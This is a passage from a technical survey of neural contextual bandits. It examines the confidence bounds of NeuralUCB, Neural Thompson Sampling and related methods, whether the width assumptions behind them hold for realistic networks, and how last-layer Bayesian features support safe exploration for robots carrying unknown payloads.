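β_t = √(1 + a) · (R√(log det Z_t + b + 2 log(1/δ)) + S) + (1 + C·tL)(c + e).

The four lowercase letters are error terms. The sizes below omit constants and a factor of √(log m) in a, b and e.

| Term | Size at round t | Error it covers |
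|---|---|---|
| a | L⁴ t^(7/6) m^(−1/6) | effect of changing features on Z |
| b | L⁴ t^(5/3) m^(−1/6) | effect of changing features on log det Z |
| c | (1 − ηm)^(J/2) √t | gradient descent with step size η stopping early |
| e | L^(7/2) t^(13/6) m^(−1/6) | gap between the trained network and linear regression on the initial features |

More training steps reduce c, but only more width reduces the other three. If all four were zero, the multiplier would be S + R√(log det Z_t + 2 log(1/δ)), which is the bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues for linear regression, with S in place of the norm bound B.

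The error terms shrink slowly as the network widens, since halving a quantity of order m^(−1/6) requires a network 64 times as wide. The term e is also multiplied by a factor that grows like t, so its contribution to β_t grows like t^(19/6) m^(−1/6). Holding that contribution constant therefore requires a width proportional to t¹⁹, ignoring logarithms. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues replaced the formula with a constant chosen by grid search.

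### How the proof meets the three conditions

The proof's confidence lemma shows that, with high probability, the trained weights stay close in every round to a weight vector θ* that reproduces the expected rewards. The matrix Z determines how much an error in each direction counts toward this distance. The lemma requires the same three conditions as any kernel bound.

Realizability only requires matching the true function at the TK contexts that appear during the run. A sufficiently wide network has more gradient features than there are contexts, so a weighted sum of the features can exactly fit any reward values at those contexts. This requires the matrix H of NTK values between all the contexts to be positive definite, with every eigenvalue at least some λ₀ > 0. Zhou and colleagues note that this holds if no two contexts are parallel. They can therefore claim to assume nothing about the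 reward function except that it is bounded.

However, the second condition reintroduces an assumption about the reward function. The user must supply a number S ≥ √(2 rᵀH⁻¹r), where r is the vector of expected rewards at all the contexts. The quantity rᵀH⁻¹r is the squared distance that the weights must move to fit these rewards, and the factor 2 allows for the difference between the finite network's kernel and its limit. S must therefore be large if contexts with nearly the same gradients have different rewards. If the reward function has RKHS norm at most B for the NTK, S = √2·B is enough. Otherwise, S may have to grow with the length of the run.

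The gradients at θ₀ meet the third condition because they do not depend on the noise. The proof applies the bound for linear regression to these initial features, then shows that the penalty in step 5 keeps the trained network close to the linear model. At θ₀ the output is zero, so if the observed rewards are at most 1, the loss is at most t/2. Training that lowers the loss can't move the weights further than √(t/m) from θ₀, because beyond that distance the penalty alone would exceed t/2. The bound in the paper is twice this distance.

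These results require a network width polynomial in T, K, L and 1/λ₀. Matching the rewards exactly takes a width of order T⁴K⁴/λ₀⁴, and the later steps need higher powers of T.

### From intervals to regret

While the intervals hold, the best option's expected reward is at most its U, which is at most the chosen option's U. The chosen option's U is at most its expected reward plus 2βσ, so the regret in each round is at most 2βσ, ignoring small errors from the network's finite width.

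Step 4 multiplies the determinant of Z by 1 + σ² in each round, so log det Z equals the sum of log(1 + σ²) over all rounds so far. This means σ can be large in only a limited number of rounds. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the σ's by √T times a quantity of order √(log det Z).

To express the result without reference to the options chosen, Zhou and colleagues use the effective dimension

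d̃ = log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

The effective dimension d̃ measures roughly how many independent directions the contexts occupy. For 1,000 contexts with λ = 1 and k(x, x) = 1, d̃ is about 1 if the contexts are nearly identical, about 6.7 if they form ten unrelated groups of 100 near-copies each, and about 100 if they are all unrelated. If a kernel has finitely many features and its feature vectors have length at most 1, d̃ is at most the number of features.

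The regret bound is then, with λ = 1, D = d̃ log(1 + TK) and training run to convergence,

regret ≤ 3√T · √(D + 2) · (R√(D + 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) + 2S) + 1.

If S stays bounded, this bound is of order d̃√T, up to logarithmic factors. With K = 4, d̃ = 5, R = 0.1, S = 2 and δ = 0.05, it is about 130,000 for a million rounds, or 0.13 per round. For 10,000 rounds it is about 10,600, which is more than the largest possible regret.

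### Sampling from the interval

Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each option from a distribution that reflects the algorithm's uncertainty, then picks the option with the highest draw rather than the highest upper bound. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian whose mean is the network's output and whose standard deviation is νσ(x), where σ again comes from the gradients of all the layers and ν is a confidence multiplier. The paper proves a regret bound of the same order, d̃√T.

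Optimism no longer holds in every round, so the proof also shows that each draw exceeds the true expected reward, up to a small error, with probability at least 1/(4e√π), or about 5%. That probability is high enough to keep the algorithm from going a long time without choosing the best option.

The algorithm also computes the gradient for its matrix after retraining on the newest reward, whereas NeuralUCB computes it before. Computing it afterwards makes the gradient depend on the noise in that reward, which breaks the third condition. The proof again relies on the network's width to make the difference small.

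For safety, the proof contains a more convenient statement than the one for NeuralUCB. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every option offered,

|r(x) − f(x; θ)| ≤ νσ(x) + ε(m).

The extra error ε(m) covers imperfect training and the difference between a finite network and its linear approximation. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier analyses of Thompson sampling have no such term. The largest part of it grows like T^(13/6) m^(−1/6), so if the number of rounds T doubles, the network width m must increase about 8,000-fold to keep ε(m) the same.

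### Adaptive data and smoother networks

A regret bound of order d̃√T is sublinear only if the effective dimension d̃ grows more slowly than √T. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (Salgia, Vakili and Zhao, 2022) states its results in terms of the information gain, which equals the effective dimension up to logarithmic factors. For ReLU networks on d-dimensional inputs, the best known upper bound on the information gain grows like T^((d−1)/d). With d = 10, the regret bounds of NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling become order T^1.4, which is vacuous because regret with bounded rewards grows at most linearly in T.

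The problem is that the information gain γ enters the regret bound twice, once through the sum of the σ's and once through the multiplier, which contains √γ because the algorithm chooses its inputs in response to past noise. If the inputs were independent of the noise, the multiplier would not need √γ. As Salgia and colleagues recount, Kassraie and Krause exploited this in SupNeuralUCB, which limits how far the choice of each input may depend on earlier rewards. The regret bound improves from γ√T to √(γT), which is T^0.95 for d = 10. This is barely sublinear, since T must grow by a factor of 10²⁰ for the guaranteed average regret to fall tenfold.

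Smoother activation functions give better regret bounds. Salgia and colleagues replace the ReLU with max(0, u)^s and prove a regret bound of order T^((2d+2s−3)/(2d+4s−4)). For d = 10, the exponent drops from 0.95 at s = 1 to 0.875 at s = 2, and it approaches 0.5 as s grows. The bound matches the one for bandits with a Matérn kernel of smoothness s − ½. Matérn kernels are a standard family whose smoothness parameter sets how rough the functions may be. The drawback is that a larger s makes the NTK's function space smoother, so a reward function with a sharp edge may have a modest norm for s = 1 and a very large one for s = 3.

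They also prove a confidence interval for a network trained on inputs that are independent of the noise. Its multiplier tends to S + 2R√(log(1/δ)) for a wide, fully trained network. This has no term that grows with the number of inputs, so the interval can only cover one input at a time. To cover N inputs together, one replaces δ by δ/N. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the noise part of the multiplier is about 6.3R. In the adaptive bound of Chowdhury and Gopalan, it is 4.2R when the information gain γ is 5 but about 32R when γ is 500, so avoiding adaptivity reduces the noise part only when γ is large.

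### Can the regret bound be linear?

Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* that the bounds for NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling can grow at least linearly in T. They decompose H into eigenvectors. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue adds to the effective dimension, while one with a small eigenvalue adds to S if the rewards have a component along it. With λ = 1, an eigenvalue of 1 adds about 0.7 to log det(I + H). An eigenvalue of 0.01 adds about 0.01, but it contributes a hundred times the squared component of r to rᵀH⁻¹r. If the rewards have a component of at least constant size along every eigenvector, each eigenvector increases the bound in one of these two ways, so the total grows at least linearly in T.

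As an example, they take a reward vector at 45 degrees to every eigenvector. No such vector exists when there are more than two eigenvectors, because the squared cosines must sum to 1. Their accompanying remark gives the weaker condition that the argument uses, which is that the reward vector's inner product with each eigenvector is at least a constant. A second result for Neural Thompson Sampling applies to any rewards, provided that λ₀ does not shrink as T grows. In a fixed number of dimensions, however, λ₀ tends to zero because the contexts eventually crowd together.

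The paper uses "linear regret" in its headings, but its theorems concern only the upper bounds on regret, so an algorithm can still perform well even if its bound is useless.

But for arbitrary bounded rewards, linear regret is sometimes unavoidable. If every round offers two new contexts, all orthogonal to each other, and a coin flip before the run gives each context a reward of 0 or 1, past rewards don't help predict new ones. Any algorithm earns ½ per round on average, while the better of the two options earns ¾, so the expected regret is T/4. This case meets the assumptions of NeuralUCB because the rewards are bounded and λ₀ stays well above zero. The NeuralUCB bound is valid here but uninformative, because S² grows in proportion to T, and so does d̃ up to a logarithmic factor. A limit on S that does not grow with T would exclude this case, so a neural bandit needs a norm bound as much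 as a kernel method does.

Deb and colleagues propose an alternative that avoids the effective dimension. It builds on a method by Foster and Rakhlin that turns any algorithm for online regression (predicting each outcome just before it arrives) into a bandit algorithm. The network predicts a loss for each of the K options, and the algorithm picks one at random, favoring options with lower predicted losses. If b is the option with the lowest predicted loss, every other option a gets probability 1/(K + g·(predicted loss of a − predicted loss of b)), where g is a parameter, and b gets the rest. With four options, predicted losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and g = 100, the probabilities are about 88%, 7%, 3% and 2%.

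"Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression" adds a small random perturbation to the network's output so that the training loss has a unique minimum. It then proves that an algorithm called NeuSquareCB has regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. The bound for a variant, NeuFastCB, replaces T with the total loss of the best policy. Both results assume a positive-definite NTK matrix and a very wide network. They are also difficult to reconcile with the coin-flip example, where no algorithm can achieve regret below T/4. Either the constants hidden in the bound depend on the dimension of the contexts, which must grow with T to fit so many orthogonal vectors, or the theorem needs a further assumption about the rewards.

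A more basic drawback for safe exploration is that this approach computes no confidence intervals and gives every option some chance of selection, even those it predicts will perform worst.

### Could a safe set use these intervals?

Regret is a sum over all rounds, so a bound on it still allows occasional disasters. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds is an excellent result for a news site, but for a walking robot it could mean 100 falls. NeuralUCB even favours risky options, because it picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, and a wider interval raises that bound while reducing the lower bound, which safety depends on.

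A safe set needs the confidence interval itself. Zhang and colleagues state one directly, and the lemma of Zhou and colleagues leads to a similar one. To see this, split the error of the trained network into three parts:

r(x) − f(x; θ) = φ(x; θ)ᵀ√m(θ* − θ) + (φ(x; θ₀) − φ(x; θ))ᵀ√m(θ* − θ₀) + (√m φ(x; θ)ᵀ(θ − θ₀) − f(x; θ)).

The lemma bounds the first part by βσ(x). The second part is the effect of changing features and the third is the error of the linear approximation, and both shrink as the network gets wider. If ε is an upper bound on their sum, an input counts as safe when f(x; θ) − βσ(x) − ε ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold. With high probability, every input that passes this test in any round is truly safe.

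| Algorithm | Regret bound, up to logarithms | Interval in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | d̃√T | every round and offered context, plus error ε |
| Neural Thompson Sampling | d̃√T | every round and offered context, plus error ε(m) |
| Salgia and colleagues' algorithm | √(γT) | only for inputs independent of the noise, plus an error that shrinks with width |
| NeuSquareCB | √(KT) claimed | none |

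NeuralUCB's upper bound U omits ε. This is harmless for regret, because an error of 1/T in each of T rounds adds only 1 to the total, which is the "+ 1" at the end of the theorem. But it matters for safety, because an interval that is even slightly too narrow can make the algorithm treat an unsafe input as safe. Subtracting ε would fix this, but an engineer can't compute ε because the proofs give it only in terms of unspecified constants. More data doesn't shrink ε either, so if h = 0 and ε = 0.3, an input with a prediction of 0.2 stays outside the safe set however often the algorithm measures nearby.

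The intervals also cover only a finite list of contexts, which in safe exploration would be the candidate inputs. If the same candidates are available in every round, H has identical rows and is not positive definite, so the assumption fails as written. Defining H on only the distinct candidates easily fixes this. A fine grid still makes λ₀ small, which increases the required network width, and it also increases S if neighbouring candidates differ in value.

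One way to remove ε is to leave the network untrained. Zhou and colleagues do this in NeuralUCB₀, which fits a linear regression on the gradients at θ₀ and is equivalent to a kernel bandit with the network's initial kernel. Its confidence interval, like that of any linearised network, requires a valid norm bound but not a large width. In their experiments, though, NeuralUCB had lower regret than NeuralUCB₀, and they conclude that a trained network predicts rewards better than fixed NTK features. The two algorithms would make the same predictions at infinite width, so the advantage must come from finite width or from differences in tuning. Any part of it that comes from learned features arises in a regime where NeuralUCB's interval has not been proved valid.

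The experiments with real data also changed σ. The matrix Z has as many rows as the network has weights, so Zhou and colleagues kept only its diagonal, and Deb and colleagues did the same when they tested NeuralUCB. This can badly understate uncertainty. For example, with two features, 98 measurements of an input with φ = (1, 1)/√2 should leave σ at 1 for an input with φ = (1, −1)/√2, because the two are orthogonal. But both diagonal entries of Z are 50, so the approximation gives σ = 0.14. A regret experiment may not reveal the error, since it records only the rewards of the options chosen.

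The interval of Salgia and colleagues suggests a different design. Its σ uses only the gradients at θ₀ and doesn't depend on the rewards, so an algorithm could select a whole batch of the most uncertain inputs in the current safe set, measure them all, and train a network on that batch alone. Conditional on the earlier batches, the inputs would be independent of the new noise, as the interval requires. The algorithm would waste data by leaving older batches out of each new interval, and it would still have to assume the network is wide enough.

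### Total violation or no violation

A bandit problem can also include an explicit safety constraint. An option x is safe if q(x) ≥ 0, where q is a second unknown function. The algorithm trains a second network for q and computes intervals for q in the same way. Its guarantees depend on which end of the interval it uses to exclude options.

An optimistic algorithm allows any option whose upper bound for q is at least 0. If the interval contains the true q(x), then q(x) is no lower than −2βσ(x), apart from the finite-width error. The regret argument also applies to the sum of the violations, meaning the amounts by which q(x) falls below 0, so this sum grows like √T when the multiplier and the information gain grow slowly. The average violation per round tends to zero, but a single violation can be as large as the full width of the interval, and the largest can occur early, when σ is highest.

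A pessimistic algorithm, such as SafeOpt, chooses only options whose lower bound for q is at least 0. With probability 1 − δ, it never violates the constraint, provided that the interval includes ε. However, it may never reach the best safe option if unsafe or uncertain options separate that option from the initial safe ones. Its regret relative to the best safe option can then grow linearly, so a low-regret theorem for NeuralUCB does not carry over. An optimistic algorithm avoids this problem because it never excludes a truly safe option while its intervals hold.

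## Do the width assumptions hold for networks of ordinary size?

Networks of ordinary size generally do not meet the width assumptions behind the neural bandit proofs. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested NTK theory's predictions about training speed, uncertainty and the forgetting of earlier tasks, and found that none held for realistic architectures. More recent work calculates how wide a network would have to be, or computes uncertainty in ways that don't rely on width. The second approach does well on benchmarks, but nobody has proved a uniform confidence bound for it.

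### Jacobian stability

The first test concerns natural gradient descent, a training method that rescales each step using the curvature of the loss. Earlier theory had shown that it converges quickly under two conditions. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the network's gradients at the N training inputs, so that JJᵀ is the empirical NTK matrix, and let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix at the initial weights θ₀. The first condition is that λ_min is positive. The second, Jacobian stability, requires some C ≤ ½ such that

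‖J(θ) − J(θ₀)‖ ≤ (C/3)√λ_min

for all weights θ within a distance ρ = 3‖r‖/√λ_min of θ₀, where r is the vector of initial errors. C would be zero for an exactly linear model. Since √λ_min is the smallest singular value of J, the gradients may change by at most a sixth of that value. A change as large as √λ_min can make the gradients at different inputs linearly dependent, and the neural bandit proofs also need to exclude this.

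Wenger and colleagues drew random weights at distance ρ from θ₀ and computed C' = 3‖J(θ) − J(θ₀)‖/√λ_min. The condition fails if any value exceeds ½.

| Network | Training data | C' |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer ReLU network | 16 points in the plane | above ½ at all widths, up to 10 million |
| ReLU networks with 3 and 5 layers | the same 16 points | well above ½, and higher with more depth |
| WideResNet with 10 layers | subsets of the CIFAR-10 images | many orders of magnitude above ½, and higher with more data |

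The two-layer network was a simple case, with a slightly noisy sine wave as the target and only the hidden weights trainable. A theorem guarantees both conditions if the network is wide enough. The first was easy to meet, as λ_min rose sharply at about 500 units. The second is harder to meet because the change in J shrinks only like m^(−1/6), where m is the width, the same slow rate as NeuralUCB's error terms.

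The test is strict, because a network could fail it and still stay nearly linear along its actual training path. In the linearised model, training moves the weights by at most ‖r‖/√λ_min, a third of ρ, and in particular directions rather than random ones.

In a study of forgetting, Wenger and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of image tasks and measured how far the weights moved. In a two-layer network, the relative change in the weights approached zero with increasing width, as the theory predicts. In WideResNets trained for 50 epochs per task, it stayed large even at widths beyond those used in practice. After only five epochs per task, wider WideResNets forgot less, but mainly because they had learned less.

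### The multiplier in theory and in practice

In the second test, Wenger and colleagues compared the formula for the confidence multiplier β in NeuralUCB's regret proof with simpler alternatives. They used six classification data sets from the UCI repository, turned into bandit problems with 2 to 26 classes. Their network had two hidden layers of 100 or 1,024 units. Each run started with ten random choices, and they retrained the network every 100 rounds.

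The theoretical multiplier had the second-highest regret and was often no better than choosing at random. Making the network ten times as wide had no visible effect. Of the constant values tried for β (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10), 0.01 did best. Setting β to 1 and fitting the scale of σ by marginal likelihood (the probability that the model assigns to the observed data) did almost as well.

Their plot of the theoretical multiplier shows it quickly becoming very large, even for such a shallow network. A rough calculation explains why. With the unspecified constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored, the largest error term in the formula of Zhou and colleagues is

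(1 + tL) · L^(7/2) · t^(13/6) · m^(−1/6),

where t is the round and L the number of layers. For L = 3 and t = 100, this is about 140 million with 100 units and 96 million with 1,024 units. To bring it down to 1, the network would need about 10⁵¹ units per layer. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with a multiplier of this size the predictions hardly matter and the algorithm simply picks the option with the largest σ.

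### What this does to a safe set

An input counts as safe when μ − βσ ≥ h. In the earlier example, the threshold h is 0, the prediction μ is 0.25 and the kernel has k(x, x) = 1, so σ is 1 before any measurement and never higher.

| Multiplier β | Where it comes from | Largest σ at which the input counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | NeuralUCB formula at round 100, constants set to 1 | 0.0000000025 |
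| 1.42 | Chowdhury–Gopalan bound for a known kernel | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | lowest regret in the bandit experiments | 25 |

With the theoretical multiplier, σ would have to be so small that the safe set could hardly grow. Measuring the same input repeatedly widens the interval there, because σ shrinks like t^(−1/2) while the multiplier, at a fixed network width, grows like t^(19/6).

With β = 0.01, the interval runs from 0.24 to 0.26, so the input passes before the algorithm has measured anything. If the true value is −0.02, the algorithm will try an unsafe input. In a real network, the scale of σ also depends on the assumed variance of the weights, so 0.01 doesn't have the same effect in every network. But it has no safety justification at any scale, because it was chosen only for low regret.

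Finding the best constant also takes several trial runs. Wenger and colleagues note that this defeats the purpose of online learning, since a real application may not allow experiments beforehand. A walking robot, for example, would fall during trial runs with a bad constant.

Wenger and colleagues recommend marginal likelihood, which avoids the trial runs but gives much narrower intervals than a worst-case bound. If we fit a factor s that multiplies σ to N noise-free observations y with kernel matrix K, the marginal likelihood is highest at s² = yᵀK⁻¹y/N. Any function that passes through the data has an RKHS norm of at least √(yᵀK⁻¹y), so a valid norm bound B must be at least √N times as large as s, or ten times as large with 100 observations. The fitted scale is reasonable if the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, but the safety proofs don't assume this. With β =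 1, the true value falls below the interval about 16% of the time even when the Gaussian model is perfectly specified.

### Limits of the tests, and some replies

Wenger and colleagues limit their claims to current architectures in the NTK parametrisation. They don't study alternatives such as the maximal update parametrisation, and they accept that much wider networks may follow the theory. Their bandit experiments used PyTorch's default parametrisation instead, but regret was similarly poor under both parametrisations on the one data set where they compared them. They claim only that the kernel regime doesn't explain why neural bandits work when they do, not that neural bandits always perform badly.

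Some networks of ordinary width stay in the kernel regime, close to their initial weights, at least on an easy task. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) reports training networks of width 128 to 512 to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits. Over 250 epochs with a small step size, the weights moved a total distance of only 0.15 to 0.18. At width 1,024 the network reached the edge of the regime. Halving the step size brought it back, but over the same number of epochs this also halves the amount of training. Small movement by itself doesn't give a valid value for β.

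Some infinite-width predictions also hold for averages. In *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025) studied how much the test loss varies between networks with different initial weights, comparing theory with experiment on two image tasks and on energy measurements from a particle detector. With enough training data, the ratio of the loss's standard deviation to its mean stopped depending on the amount of data, at both finite and infinite width. They suggest that the infinite-width ratio could therefore approximate the finite-width one. For safety, though, we need to know the error at a particular input, and the test loss is an average over many inputs.

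### Explicit widths and finite-width corrections

Most proofs leave out the constants, so an engineer can't use them to work out how wide a network must be. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) provides numbers. Zhu wrote the convergence argument for a two-layer network in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. The theorem covers smooth, bounded activations such as tanh, but not ReLU.

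The theorem guarantees that the kernel stays nearly constant during training only if the width is at least a constant times N³‖y‖²/λ₀⁴, where λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the expected kernel matrix. For 16 random inputs in eight dimensions, this is 2.5 to 5.4 quadrillion (10¹⁵) units. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, it is 10 to 55 quadrillion. The widest network in the stability test had 10 million units, so its failure on 16 points doesn't contradict a theorem of this kind.

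Halving λ₀ multiplies the required width by 16, which makes the closely spaced measurements of safe exploration especially costly.

Zhu also found that one standard step in the argument was loose. A sharper variance estimate reduces the width needed for that step by a factor of 36 to 121 in the examples. However, the step only ensures that the random initial kernel is close to its average, and it needs at most a few hundred million units, or up to 900 million in the larger example. Tightening it therefore does not change the overall requirement of quadrillions of units.

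Other results let the required width grow much more slowly. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) traces the requirement from an early N⁶/λ₀⁴ to a later result that requires only that the square root of the number of weights exceed N. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) claims equivalence to the NTK at a width proportional to N. *Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2025) proves fast convergence at a width proportional to N times the problem's dimension, but for a special network that learns to run an optimiser. These rates still omit constants. Fast convergence is also weaker than constant features, since a network can fit its training data perfectly while its features change.

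The bandit guarantees still assume wide networks. The algorithm in *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) computes σ from the initial gradients but predicts with the trained network, so the proof needs a large width to control the prediction error.

Another approach is to correct the infinite-width formulas for finite width by expanding a network's statistics in powers of 1/m, where m is the width. The first term is the infinite-width value, and the next is the leading correction. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, developed a graphical method for these calculations, borrowed from particle physics. Their first-order corrections match the averages of randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above. They also prove that, for ReLU networks, the average of Θ(x, x) needs no correction at any width.

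These tests concern networks before training. An engineer can already compute the initial kernel of any particular network exactly, so a better formula for its average adds little to a safety argument. The framework also includes the quantities needed to predict how the kernel changes during training, to first order in 1/m, but using them in a confidence bound would still require bounding the remaining error with high probability. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) comes closer by giving explicit bounds on the gap between a trained one-layer network and its infinite-width limit, and notes that such results are still scarce.

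### Uncertainty from the trained network's gradients

Perhaps the strongest practical reply is to stop assuming that the features stay constant and compute σ from the trained network's gradients. The linearised Laplace approximation does this, and Wenger and colleagues used a version of it in their bandit experiments.

The ordinary Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights θ*, with a covariance given by the inverse curvature of the loss. Networks run with weights drawn from this Gaussian tend to predict poorly. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the problem as severe underfitting and gives the usual explanation, that the standard formula for the curvature implicitly belongs to a linearised network. The linearised Laplace approximation uses the same linear approximation as the kernel regime,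 but takes the gradients φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ*) at the trained weights instead of the initial ones.

Suppose the noise has variance R² and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance s². The predictive variance is then s² times the Gaussian-process formula for σ², with λ = R²/s² and the empirical NTK at the trained weights as the kernel. *laplax* (2025) points out that the covariance remains valid even when training has not reached an exact minimum of the loss.

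The formula can be used at any width, but the confidence bound no longer applies, because the gradients at θ* depend on the noise in the training data. The scale of σ is also partly arbitrary, because rescaling a network's weights can change σ without changing the predictions, as in the earlier example of halved features. As *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes, the linear approximation can be poor far from the training data, which is where a reliable σ matters most for safe exploration.

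Even so, the benchmark results are good. In *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) linearise a trained network and train many copies of the linear model from slightly different starting weights. For squared loss, the spread of the copies' predictions follows the noise-free Gaussian-process variance for the empirical NTK, times a factor tuned afterwards. On the Protein regression data, their method's calibration error (the gap between stated and actual coverage) was 0.002, the same as for the linearised Laplace approximation, compared with 0.011 for an ensemble of separately trained networks. Their method took 1.4 seconds, and the ensemble took about 1,000 seconds.

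In *AdaptNTK*, Ananth and Yue (2026) apply the same kind of variance to networks that predict the forces between atoms. They shorten the gradient vectors with a random projection and prove that, for a fixed list of inputs, this changes the variance only slightly if the projection keeps enough dimensions. This makes the projection safer than the diagonal approximation in the NeuralUCB experiments. The uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the actual force errors, so it helps identify the least reliable predictions. But the correlation would be the same if every σ were ten times smaller, so it can't be used to decide how wide the intervals should be.

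The width can instead come from held-out data. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical formula for β, and also increases σ until the interval μ ± 1.96σ contains at least 95% of the validation points. It claims this preserves the guarantee if the validation data are separate and the adjustment happens only between runs. But 95% coverage on validation data is much weaker than a bound that holds everywhere. If each interval independently has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true value, the chance that none does so in 100 experiments is only about 8%. Coverage may also be lower at the inputs an exploring algorithm chooses, because they differ from the validation data.

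Coverage also depends on how many weights the model treats as uncertain. In the linearised model, treating some weights as known can only reduce the predictive variance. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) compares ways of choosing which weights to keep uncertain, and measures how often nominal 95% intervals contain the truth. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the two methods it proposes, *Gradient-Laplace* and *Greedy-Laplace*, had more reliable coverage than existing methods, such as keeping only the last layer uncertain.

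## What can be guaranteed when only the last layer is uncertain?

If an engineer trains the earlier layers on separate data and then freezes them, a network of any width with a Bayesian last layer can have the same kind of guarantee as a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. The true function must still be an exact weighted sum of the features, which is rarely the case. Even a small misfit widens the intervals by an amount that more data can't remove.

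### Regression on fixed features

Let φ(x) be the d outputs of the last hidden layer, and suppose that f(x) = θ\*ᵀφ(x) for some unknown weights θ\*. The engineer gives the weights a Gaussian prior with mean θ₀ and covariance λV₀⁻¹, where λ is the assumed noise variance. After t observations, the posterior density is proportional to the exponential of −1/(2λ) times

‖y − Φθ‖² + (θ − θ₀)ᵀV₀(θ − θ₀).

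This expression is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is Gaussian. Its minimum gives the mean θ̂ and its curvature gives the covariance λV⁻¹:

V = V₀ + ΦᵀΦ and θ̂ = V⁻¹(V₀θ₀ + Φᵀy).

The prediction is μ(x) = φ(x)ᵀθ̂, and the predictive variance is σ²(x) = λφ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(x). The matrix V has d rows regardless of the number of observations, so an update takes no more computation at step 10,000 than at step 10. With a full Gaussian process, the computation per update grows with the number of observations.

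To bound the error, write η for the vector of noise values, so that y = Φθ\* + η. Substituting this into the formula for θ̂ gives

θ̂ − θ\* = V⁻¹Φᵀη − V⁻¹V₀(θ\* − θ₀).

The second term is the pull of the prior. Its effect on the prediction at x is at most Bσ(x), where B² is an upper limit on (θ\* − θ₀)ᵀV₀(θ\* − θ₀)/λ. This B is the familiar norm bound, applied to the gap between f and the prior's prediction. The martingale argument of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues controls the noise term at all steps at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every input and every step,

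|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x), with β = B + (R/√λ) √(log(det V / det V₀) + 2 log(1/δ)).

The log-determinant measures how much the data have narrowed down the weights. With V₀ = I and feature vectors of length at most 1, it can't exceed d log(1 + t/d). For 64 features, with λ = 1, B = 1, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β is at most 2.15 after 400 observations and 2.65 after 4,000. The corresponding formula for NeuralUCB gave values in the millions by round 100, because it had to account for features that change during training.

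### A robot that tests its payload first

*Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) applied this bound to robots that carry unknown payloads. The robot's next state is the sum of a known function of its current state and controls, an unknown function g, and bounded noise. The function g depends on hidden parameters, such as the payload's mass, that vary between tasks but stay constant within each one.

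Before deployment, the engineer simulates many payloads and trains one network for all of them. The training method, ALPaCA, fits the features, the prior mean and V₀ together by maximising the probability of each simulated trajectory when only the last layer adapts along the way. On the real task, the robot also updates only the last layer, so the features can't depend on the noise in the new measurements.

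The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

1. The robot starts in a region where a known backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely, whatever the payload.
2. For every payload, some weight vector reproduces g exactly, at all states and controls.
3. The prior is wide enough. For each of the n state variables, the true weights lie in a certain ellipsoid around the prior mean with probability at least 1 − δ/(2n).

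The third assumption supplies B, which is about 7.4 with 32 features, six state variables and δ = 0.1. Lew and colleagues note that an engineer can check the second and third assumptions on validation data, but the check is demanding. The third assumption allows a failure rate of 0.83% per state variable, and confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 360 randomly drawn payloads with no failures. The assumption also covers only payloads from the training distribution.

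Their first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights stay inside the confidence ellipsoids at all times. The planner computes the set of states the robot could reach at each future step, given any weights in the ellipsoids and any allowed noise values. It looks for controls that keep all these sets clear of obstacles and bring the robot to the goal region. If no such plan exists, the robot explores by following a trajectory that is informative about the weights and returns it to the initial safe region. It then tries again with smaller ellipsoids.

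The second theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot satisfies every constraint at every step and the exploration problem always has a solution. The safety guarantee is a joint chance constraint, meaning that one probability covers all constraints and all times. If a safe plan to the goal eventually exists, the robot reaches the goal, but the theorem puts no limit on how long exploration takes.

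The second assumption is that the earlier layers are exactly right. The proof uses it to write the observations as Φθ\* + η, and again to conclude that the reachable sets contain the robot's real trajectory.

Lew and colleagues simulated a free-flying robot carrying payloads past obstacles, with 250 randomised problems per setting. A run succeeded if the robot met all constraints and reached the goal. The network had two layers of 64 units and 32 output features. Lew and colleagues used the theoretical β, which most practitioners shrink.

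| Planner | Success, low noise | Success, high noise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained features, δ = 0.1 | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Trained features, δ = 0.5 | 93.2% | 82.8% |
| 128 random Fourier features, δ = 0.1 | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Trained features, uncertainty in the weights ignored | 19.6% | 37.2% |

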